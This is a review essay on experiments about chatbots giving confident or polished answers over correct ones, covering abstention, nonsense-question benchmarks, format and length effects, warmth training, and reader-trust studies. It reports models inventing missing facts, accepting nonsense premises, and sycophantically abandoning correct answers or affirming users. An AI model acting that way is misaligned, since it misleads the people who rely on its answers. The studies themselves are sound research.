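For some tests, the researchers took familiar mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, a problem might say that six buses carry 24 pupils each and then ask how many pupils went on the trip. Without the first part, the question can't be answered. A model called s1 sometimes invented the missing facts and then solved the problem using them. The researchers also kept the complete problems in the test so they could check whether a model could do the mathematics.

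Weak reasoning is an unlikely explanation for models' failure to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1 with the models they were built from, which lacked the added training in reasoning. That training made s1 more accurate on problems with answers, but the two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. Giving s1 more room to reason generally raised its accuracy further without improving its abstention, which got worse on one set of problems.

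Misreading doesn't explain all of the failures either. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. The written doubts are imperfect evidence, because s1's developers had trained it to question itself, and it also expressed doubt about some answerable problems. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an instruction describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. The models must therefore have been able to recognise some of the questions they shouldn't answer.

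The likely cause is a habit of giving a definite answer. The researchers looked for the source of this habit by testing Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during instruction fine-tuning and training on preference data, except on questions with missing details. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Rewarded guessing seems to explain this pattern better than judges' taste for confident prose does.

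### Nonsense in professional language

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 professional-sounding questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each uses real terms in a plausible sentence but has no sensible answer. One asks about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of parts of a company board's resolution, which is not something a lawyer can measure.

Three LLM judges classify each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense. In early 2026 Arena published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Rates of clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

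| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

A chatbot that responded only to the surface of a question would do very badly here, because these questions look answerable only on the surface. Mistral Large's result fits the strong version of the claim, but Claude's is close to the opposite. Both were trained to predict text, so that kind of training doesn't necessarily produce the weakness. The weakness can also change quickly, since an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 43 per cent.

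Clear pushback is a strict standard, and a model can fall short of it without accepting the nonsense. In May 2026, Gostev, who publishes the *BullshitBench v2* data on GitHub as petergpt, added results for GPT-5.5's chat version. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the other 27.

The scores may also understate how often models notice the problem, according to an unsigned analysis, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply zero. The critique argues that the scoring treats noticing nonsense and refusing to engage with it as the same thing.

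A keyword search found explicit signs of recognition in 194 of the 3,242 replies that the judges had marked as accepting the nonsense, or 6 per cent. When the critique gave these replies partial credit on the 0-to-2 scale, OpenAI's average rose from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36, so the missing credit explains almost none of the gap between them. But a keyword search can't detect recognition that isn't expressed in the reply.

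In the critique's 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, extra reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Without extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected one legal question, telling the user there was "zero attributable elasticity". With extra reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and assembled an answer from psychology and signalling theory.

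The critique argues that the second reply shows deeper understanding and that the scoring is wrong to penalise it. That is hard to accept, because a user who read the reply would probably still believe that the question made sense. The pair is also useful evidence against the rival explanations. Gemini had shown that it could recognise the question as nonsense, so a simple inability to understand it doesn't explain the second reply. But these are single replies, and chance could explain some of the difference.

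BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so a chatbot that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Adding sensible questions in the same style would show whether a high score reflects understanding or a readiness to object. AbstentionBench includes answerable questions, and the models tested rarely abstained on them.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed fact

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him. He's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the father survives unhurt and is explicitly identified as the surgeon, a chatbot that still answers "the mother" has given the stock answer to the original riddle, which is wrong for the new one.

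Two further questions would help find the cause of a single failure like this. The experimenter could ask the chatbot to list the facts in the riddle before answering. If it writes that the surgeon is the boy's father and still answers "the mother", it hasn't misread the text. The experimenter could also tell a new story with the same logic, perhaps about a pilot and her passenger. If the chatbot gets only the famous riddle wrong, it is probably repeating the stock answer. If it gets both wrong, weak reasoning is more likely.

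SimpleBench measures a broader ability to avoid obvious but wrong answers. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, which someone with a high-school education should be able to answer. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent. Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent, and the test's creators have since crossed out the statement that people outperform every model they tested.

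The comparison included only nine people, so a gap of 1.8 points means very little. The near tie counts against the idea that today's best models are helpless when the obvious answer is wrong. But SimpleBench combines several skills in one score and doesn't pair each trick question with an ordinary version, so a wrong choice could come from defaulting to a stock answer, poor spatial reasoning or missing a word. The AbstentionBench math problems with information deleted separate these explanations better, although the models tested on them are much older.

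### Pressure from the user

Tests for sycophancy keep the question the same and change only what the user says about it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used such tests and found that five leading chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In some tests, the chatbots dropped correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure. The critique of BullshitBench cites this research as part of Anthropic's long-standing effort to make Claude disagree with users who are wrong. That effort may help explain Claude's high scores on BullshitBench.

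More recently, researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Georgia Tech asked chatbots more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 highly rated films and 1,000 popular novels. Each chatbot wrote true and false statements about these works, judged whether the statements were true, and answered again after a user nudged it, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*. Claude resisted the nudges best. Some others "caved really badly", said KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers.

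This design checks a chatbot's answer before anyone pressures it, so simple ignorance of the right answer can't explain a later change. But no chatbot was completely consistent in telling its own true statements from its false ones, so some may have changed their answers because they were unsure to begin with.

Giving way to a user's objection can even be sensible. Suppose that users object to one in ten of a chatbot's correct answers and six in ten of its wrong ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by six. If the chatbot was 90 per cent sure, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, or 60 per cent, and it should stand by its answer. If it was 70 per cent sure, the objection leaves it only 28 per cent sure, and it should reconsider.

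Experimenters should therefore object to a chatbot's wrong answers as well as its correct ones, and see whether it changes the wrong ones more readily. If it backs down equally often in both cases, it is following the user's tone. A test that objected only to correct answers would give a high score to a chatbot that never backed down, even though that chatbot would frustrate anyone trying to correct it.

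The kind of pressure probably matters too. *The Spine Index* (September 2026), published by an automated website called The Stochastic Parrot, reported trying three ways of telling 22 models that they were wrong, one of which was a plain "you're wrong". Some models believed a study that the site had made up. Because the site is automated, its test is much weaker evidence than the university study. An invented study gives a chatbot something that looks like evidence, and a chatbot that can't look it up has little to judge it by except how plausible it sounds. A chatbot with web access could search for the study before changing its answer.

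Ulurmak and Kurban note that measured sycophancy varies with both the model's training and how researchers design the task. A chatbot's result on film questions is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a false claim about medicine, or to a user who supplied a reference.

### How often the best models fail

The newest models rarely get simple questions wrong, but most people would find some of their mistakes surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

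The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a group of four versions of a question as solved only if a model answered all four correctly on repeated tries. By this measure, the same models averaged 85.8 per cent, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4 per cent. When the researchers gave credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, all five solved every group, which shows that they could answer these questions but did not do so every time.

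Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that makes a random mistake on 3 per cent of tries would answer all four questions in a group correctly on both tries only 78 per cent of the time (0.97⁸ = 0.78). With four tries at each question, that falls to 61 per cent. The best models did better than either figure, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain groups rather than spread evenly. Something about the questions in those groups was difficult for the models, even though people find them easy.

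Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. These errors look much more like misreading the pictures than attachment to a familiar answer.

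If the same share applied to the five best models, their other errors would total about 1 per cent of single tries or less. Even that probably overstates the rate for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. This removed the questions that were easy for all of those models.

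This is strong evidence against the strong version of the claim. A chatbot that matched questions to stock answers would be unlikely to get so many close variants right, especially as 432 of the 544 questions are private. But the weaker models were far less reliable. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of groups solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

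Most of the remaining errors don't support the middle version either, because a preference for polished answers doesn't explain why a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, as one would expect if many text errors were lapses that a model could catch by working through the problem, while vision errors began with misreading the picture. But the exam doesn't measure how the same models respond to pressure, because each question stands alone and no user insists on a wrong answer.

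## Tests that change the required form of the answer

The right advice about freezing eggs is the same whether the user wants a paragraph, a single line or a completed form. An experimenter can therefore ask the same question, change the required form of the answer, and see whether accuracy changes.

These tests are direct evidence about whether chatbots put form ahead of correctness only if the chatbot uses the tested form by default. If a user demands a one-word answer and gets a wrong one, the user chose the form, so the error isn't evidence of what training taught the chatbot to prefer. It shows only that form can affect content, and therefore that a bad default form could cause errors. Hidden instructions from developers are an intermediate case. If a company tells its chatbot to keep every answer short, customers, who never see the instruction, will take the short answers for the chatbot's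 normal behaviour.

### Answers for another program to read

Companies often feed a chatbot's output into other software, which needs it in a fixed format. The most common is JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field, such as "reasoning" or "answer".

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how required formats affect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76 per cent right in ordinary text, 75 per cent when told to reply in JSON, and 49 per cent when also told which fields to use. Llama 3 8B fell from 75 to 65 and then 49 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89 per cent throughout. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning every time in the strictest JSON setting. A language model writes its words in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer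 can't improve it.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. Kurt works for .txt, which has a commercial interest in structured output, but the objection is easy to check. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher when software forced its output into the required structure than when it did not: 78 per cent against 77 on the mathematics, 77 against 73 on the letters, and 44 against 41 on tracking objects as people swap them.

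However, on the first two tasks Kurt's "unstructured" prompts also asked for JSON, so only the enforcement differed. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, corrected this by asking for plain text, and Llama still lost almost no accuracy in JSON. GPT-4o-mini did lose accuracy on the swapping task, scoring 95 per cent in plain text and 90 per cent in enforced JSON. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 93 and 66 per cent. The original experiment was therefore flawed, but its conclusion held for at least one model and task.

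*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, on a larger scale. It tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. In the six open models, which had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 144 comparisons with free text, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did slightly better on average when asked for a format.

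Enforcement did cause one large failure. When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, another labelled format, its mathematics score dropped by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which fit the format but didn't answer the question. This looks like a fault in one model, since the older GPT-5 nano got 87 per cent on the same prompt.

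A JSON prompt is usually longer and more demanding than a plain one. In a newer replication, *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) therefore added a prose version of the JSON prompt that required the same restatement of the problem, known values and checked steps. The models solved competition mathematics problems with each prompt.

| Model | Short instruction, free text | Detailed instruction, free text | Detailed instruction, JSON |
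|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from Fan's cap of 2,048 tokens per answer, which cut off 49 per cent of its JSON answers. With a cap four times as high, Haiku's score rose to 84 per cent. But GPT-4o-mini never hit the cap, and raising it barely improved that model's score. Fan proposes that filling in the fields competes with solving the problem, and that only a model with spare capacity can do both.

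The size of the form matters a great deal. When Fan asked for JSON with one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90 per cent, a little above its score in free text. Lee and colleagues used similarly simple forms, which probably explains why they found no loss in the same model.

The evidence that strong models are unaffected is weaker. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the full form, it scored 60 and 63 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in the original batch. Fan blames a change in the service that runs the model, which is possible but untested. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on harder competition problems, but the difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be chance.

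### Room to reason

GPT-4o's results suggest that some formats lower accuracy so much because they leave no room for reasoning. The model got 17 per cent of Fan's problems right when the JSON contained only an answer, and 59 per cent when it also had a field for reasoning.

Lee and colleagues found a related pattern in about 110,000 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same question once in a required format and once freely. The formatted answer was shorter in 71 per cent of pairs. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened them most.

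If lost reasoning is the problem, letting the model reason first should solve it. Lee and colleagues had the models answer in plain text and then convert the answer in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines both steps in one reply by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger word, after which it has to follow the format. Models that reason privately before answering already get much of this benefit. With private reasoning turned on, Opus's loss in Fan's test shrank from 5.3 points to 2.3.

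Private reasoning did not help with writing, though. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, an LLM judge rated the texts lower in quality than texts written without it, even when the models had a reasoning stage. The ratings were about the same after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the symbols alone did not explain the lower ratings.

### When structure helps

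A required structure can also improve a model's answers. Lee and colleagues gave Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model, logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines who owns what. When it could choose its own format, it tended to start by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and its early mistakes led to more. Requiring JSON with a reasoning field made it take the clues in order, and its accuracy rose from 43 to about 51 per cent.

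This result bears on the claim more directly than most of the other losses do, because Nemotron used the table by default and the table made its answers worse. That is good evidence that a default format can reduce accuracy. To support the middle version of the claim, someone would also have to show that Nemotron learned to use tables because its training rewarded how they look.

Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, had almost the opposite fault. In free text, 16 per cent of its replies to the puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and requiring a format with a reasoning field prevented them. GPT-5.4 nano scored 7 to 14 points higher on the same puzzles with formatted answers than in free text, depending on the format. The researchers read 100 of the cases in which only its formatted answer was right. Most of the free-text failures were errors of reasoning, so the gain didn't come from how the answers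 were marked.

A required format can also improve answers. In Fan's tests, JSON raised Haiku's score on law questions by 15 points but lowered it on physics by 13. Fan attributes this to law questions being easier when the model goes through the options one by one, while physics problems need a chain of dependent steps. Fan ran only 100 questions per subject, once each, so the exact figures are rough. Tam and colleagues found that strict JSON also helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suspect that it kept the model to the permitted answers, while free text let it stray from them.

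### Demands for short answers

The simplest way to limit the space a model has to answer is to ask for a short answer. The AI testing company Giskard studied the effect of such requests with Phare, a set of tests in English, French and Spanish. According to *Phare* (2025), people reviewed every test. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reports that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models tested less resistant to hallucination, which here includes inventing facts and accepting false claims. According to *That is all*, a blog post that relays TechCrunch's coverage, resistance fell from 84 to 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop that Giskard found, and from 74 to 63 per cent for GPT-4o.

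One test question was about an agreement between France and Italy that never existed. A false answer can be as short as a date, but Dora argues that a good rebuttal needs space because the model has to point out the false assumption, explain the error and supply the correct information.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, since "There was no such agreement" is only five words long. The model may also treat the demand for brevity as an instruction to supply only the requested information, which would rule out objecting to the question. Or it may answer wrongly because it has written too little to detect the false assumption. Adding "but say so if the question assumes something untrue" to the instruction would help to separate these explanations. If the answers became more accurate without becoming longer, lack of space would not be the main cause.

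Given this finding, the complaint that chatbots write too much also seems only partly right. Chatbots may well have learned to pad their answers because judges like long ones, but some of their default length evidently comes from corrections that users need. A developer who shortens the answers to save money may lose those corrections along with the padding.

### Length and expressed values

The length of an answer can matter even when there is no correct answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers to everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status publicly. For the short answer, the model chose one of two actions. In this example, disclosure counted in favour of values including honesty and courage, and silence counted in favour of privacy and independence. The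 study used the choices from 1,360 dilemmas to score each of 301 values.

For the long answer, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. The score for a value was then

preference = −average of (position of its first argument / number of arguments)

An answer that first mentions privacy in the second of ten arguments contributes −0.2, while one that first mentions it in the eighth contributes −0.8, which indicates a weaker preference.

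In five families of small models, scores from short answers correlated only weakly with scores from long ones. Answers with 10 arguments and answers with 20 also matched each other better than either matched answers with 5. Later training, such as RLHF, made short and long answers only modestly more consistent with each other.

Length may not be the main reason for the mismatch. Choosing an action and ranking arguments are different tasks, and a person who decides to tell the truth might still start by discussing privacy. The models' preferences also varied when Nair and Wang generated several long answers to the same prompt, especially in OLMo, so part of the mismatch is random variation. The study is a good reason not to infer a chatbot's values from a multiple-choice test. But Nair and Wang did not measure accuracy, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

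### Training a warmer tone

The forms so far came from instructions, but a chatbot's tone is usually a default that its developers trained into it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o itself.

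The warm models made more errors on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn tone and agreement together. People who are trying to be kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone, so a model that learns kind language from human writing may learn to do the same. Labellers may strengthen the link by preferring warm replies to correct ones.

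Retraining by itself didn't cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm replies were also shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Telling the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

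Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a comparison was missing, because nobody had trained the models on the original replies with their tone unchanged. They did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. These are the average scores of the three models on tests that both groups of researchers used:

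| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests, rather than warmth itself.

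That is convincing for their own models, but less so for the larger ones in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used small models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so the harm from retraining may have hidden any effect of tone. In the earlier study, too, only the smallest model's score fell on a test of broad knowledge. The larger models made more errors after warm training than after cold training on the same conversations, and a mismatch with the tests can't explain that difference, because it would affect both. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from warmth lowering accuracy and how much from a direct style raising it, which training the larger models on the original replies would show.

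Shi and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that tone matters. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, with either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as a firm one for users with mistaken opinions. One test measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it states without pressure. Training with a warm tone throughout lowered all three models' honesty scores, including Llama's from 50 to 27 per cent. With the suited tone, Llama's score fell only to 42 per cent, and Qwen's rose from 31 to 51. But the firm replies may also have disagreed with users more often, so the two sets could have differed in content as well as tone.

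Instructions about tone had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent as the instructions called for more warmth. When Shi and colleagues told it to save its warmth for emotional messages, it stayed within about a point of its original score. Llama did much better at mathematics under a long instruction to be warm, probably because the detail prompted more careful reasoning, but its score on medical reasoning halved. Even under the instructions that reduced sycophancy most, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89 per cent of the time on a test designed to invite it, and Llama 77 per cent.

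## Experiments on readers

A polished style could do harm even if it didn't affect a chatbot's accuracy, because readers might be less likely to notice errors. Votes between answers can't show whether this happens, since a voter may like an answer without believing it or acting on it. Researchers have therefore taken answers they knew to be right or wrong, varied the style, and asked readers how credible the answers seemed or what they planned to do next.

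### Fluent and wrong, or curt and right

In a study at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

Equal ratings don't show that readers missed the errors. If readers took off a point for the mistakes and added one for fluency, the two chatbots would get the same rating even if every reader had noticed every mistake. They would also get the same rating if readers cared about neither accuracy nor style. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing versions of each chatbot, fluent and curt, with and without errors. If readers had missed the errors, the two versions of each chatbot would get about the same rating.

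### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how readers judge answers they can't easily check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, they asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now old, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

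In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. The researchers measured how often readers rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

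The other 179 people took part in a second experiment, which varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The chatbot's answer was the same in every version, and each participant saw only one version of each question.

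Readers were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement. The data comparing long and short explanations were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none (a Bayes factor of 25). But the extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

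This is good evidence that length can make people trust an answer more than it deserves. The experiment didn't test form alone, because a longer explanation also makes more claims. Readers may have had reason to take detail as a good sign, since a chatbot that can give detailed reasons might be right more often outside the experiment. But here the researchers set the length by instruction, so it didn't indicate accuracy.

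The study's other finding, that readers overestimated the models' accuracy in general, is less convincing. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions right. Anyone used to a more accurate chatbot would have looked overconfident in the models. The comparison of lengths doesn't have this problem, because the same questions appeared with every kind of explanation.

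More scepticism wouldn't necessarily have helped these readers, because doubting an answer is useful only if the reader knows better or can check elsewhere. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When the two differed, the readers were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent.

Confident wording had an even clearer effect than length. Readers gave higher probabilities to answers that began "I am sure" than to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to those that began "I am not sure". In a study of only 24 people, described by Aalborg University in Denmark, participants also found confident answers more credible, though some grew suspicious when the chatbot sounded very sure but couldn't support what it said.

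Retrieved passages, like fluent explanations, can leave people confident and wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) asked people to judge whether claims were true using retrieved passages, a chatbot's explanations, or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they judged wrongly. People who had only the passages were more confident than people who had only the explanations, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

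### A chatty health assistant

Liao and Sundar tested the effect of conversational style in health advice, where errors could be dangerous (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a prompt from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

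People found information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when the information was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar connect this with a common belief that machines lack human intuition, which normally makes people wary of them. The conversational assistant weakened that belief.

Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling truth from falsehood. The style might also make true advice more credible, which could protect patients who would otherwise come to harm by ignoring it. The participants also rated an assistant they had just encountered, on a question the researchers supplied. Someone deciding about their own cancer treatment would probably check further, although a frightened person might be more easily reassured.

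The researchers also tested ways of encouraging people to check replies. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others could press a button that checked the reply against evidence, and a further group had to press it to continue. The rest had no means of checking. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button.

When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants pressed the button. Those who did may already have been more doubtful, so their lower trust is weak evidence that pressing it lowered trust. The group that had to press the button is a fairer test because its members didn't select themselves.

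In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data also had no significant effect on how much they trusted it.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave people fact-checking tools to use with a chatbot. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and the choice depended on characteristics of the user. Even good tools may therefore not reach the people who need them most. A warm style made people rely on the chatbot more, because it led them to agree with incorrect answers more often. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but they may just have been more careful.

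### Being told that you are right

A chatbot's agreement with a user changes the content of its advice as well as its tone, and this agreement can be hard to recognise as an error when the question has no settled answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

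The 49 per cent figure is easy to misread because it could mean percentage points or a relative increase. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues put the gap at 47 per cent and showed how far each model differed from a human rate of 39 per cent. Jason Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), argues that the 49 must be percentage points. He notes that the most approving model, one of Meta's Llamas, affirmed users 94 per cent of the time, 55 points more than people did. On his reading, the models' average was about 88 per cent, whereas a relative increase would make it only about 58 per cent.

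The rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. In the preprint, the typical model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 requests for advice, and most of its other replies took no clear position. Counting these other replies in different ways didn't change the overall pattern. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all 2,000 writers behaved badly, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The preprint's tests date from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

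The published article includes three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and the preprint describes two, with 804 and 800 participants. In one of the preprint's experiments, people read about a conflict from the Reddit forum, imagined being the writer, and saw a reply telling them either that they were right or that they were wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

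| Rating | Imagined conflict: change with the agreeing chatbot | Real conflict: change with the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" (1 to 7) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +6% | +9% |
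| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The effects on people's view of the conflict were much smaller when the conflict was their own. Average willingness to repair the relationship fell from roughly 4.9 to 4.4. That is still above the middle of the scale, but half a point is a noticeable change after one short conversation. People also preferred the chatbot that caused the change.

The experiment with imagined conflicts also separated the effect of agreement from that of style. The researchers wrote each reply in two tones, one machine-like and one like a close friend's. The chatbot's verdict changed whether readers thought they were in the right, but the friendly tone made no difference to this. The friendly tone modestly affected how they saw the chatbot, and it increased moral trust more when the chatbot disagreed with them than when it agreed.

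Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, so the difference could mean that approval made people more certain, that disapproval made them less certain, or both. In the conversations about real conflicts, participants gave the chatbot only their own side, so nobody knows whether they had behaved badly. Those who had not might have been better off with the agreeing chatbot.

These two experiments also did not track whether people apologised afterwards. Lee's post mentions one exploratory measure from the published article that comes closer to behaviour, in which the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent. That is a large drop, but it was measured within the study, where apologising is easy.

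An experiment by Hall and Hart partly makes up for the lack of a neutral chatbot. According to another of Lee's posts, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees", 2026), 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its usual settings. People liked the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully.

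The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeing one on liking, enjoyment and effort, so the agreeing chatbots in such experiments do not seem to be an extreme case. But people can feel they have learned something when they have not, and they may write more when challenged because they have to defend themselves.

### When form helps

An answer that is easier to read can save readers time without reducing their understanding. The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reviewed an experiment that compared the opening sections of four Wikipedia articles with ChatGPT's texts on the same subjects, including Canada and malware. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more captivating, spent less time reading them, and understood about as much.

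That counts as a limited gain in usefulness. ChatGPT wrote new articles instead of rewording Wikipedia's, so the texts probably differed in facts as well as style. A text with fewer or simpler facts would also be quicker to read. Readers can also understand a statement without noticing that it is false.

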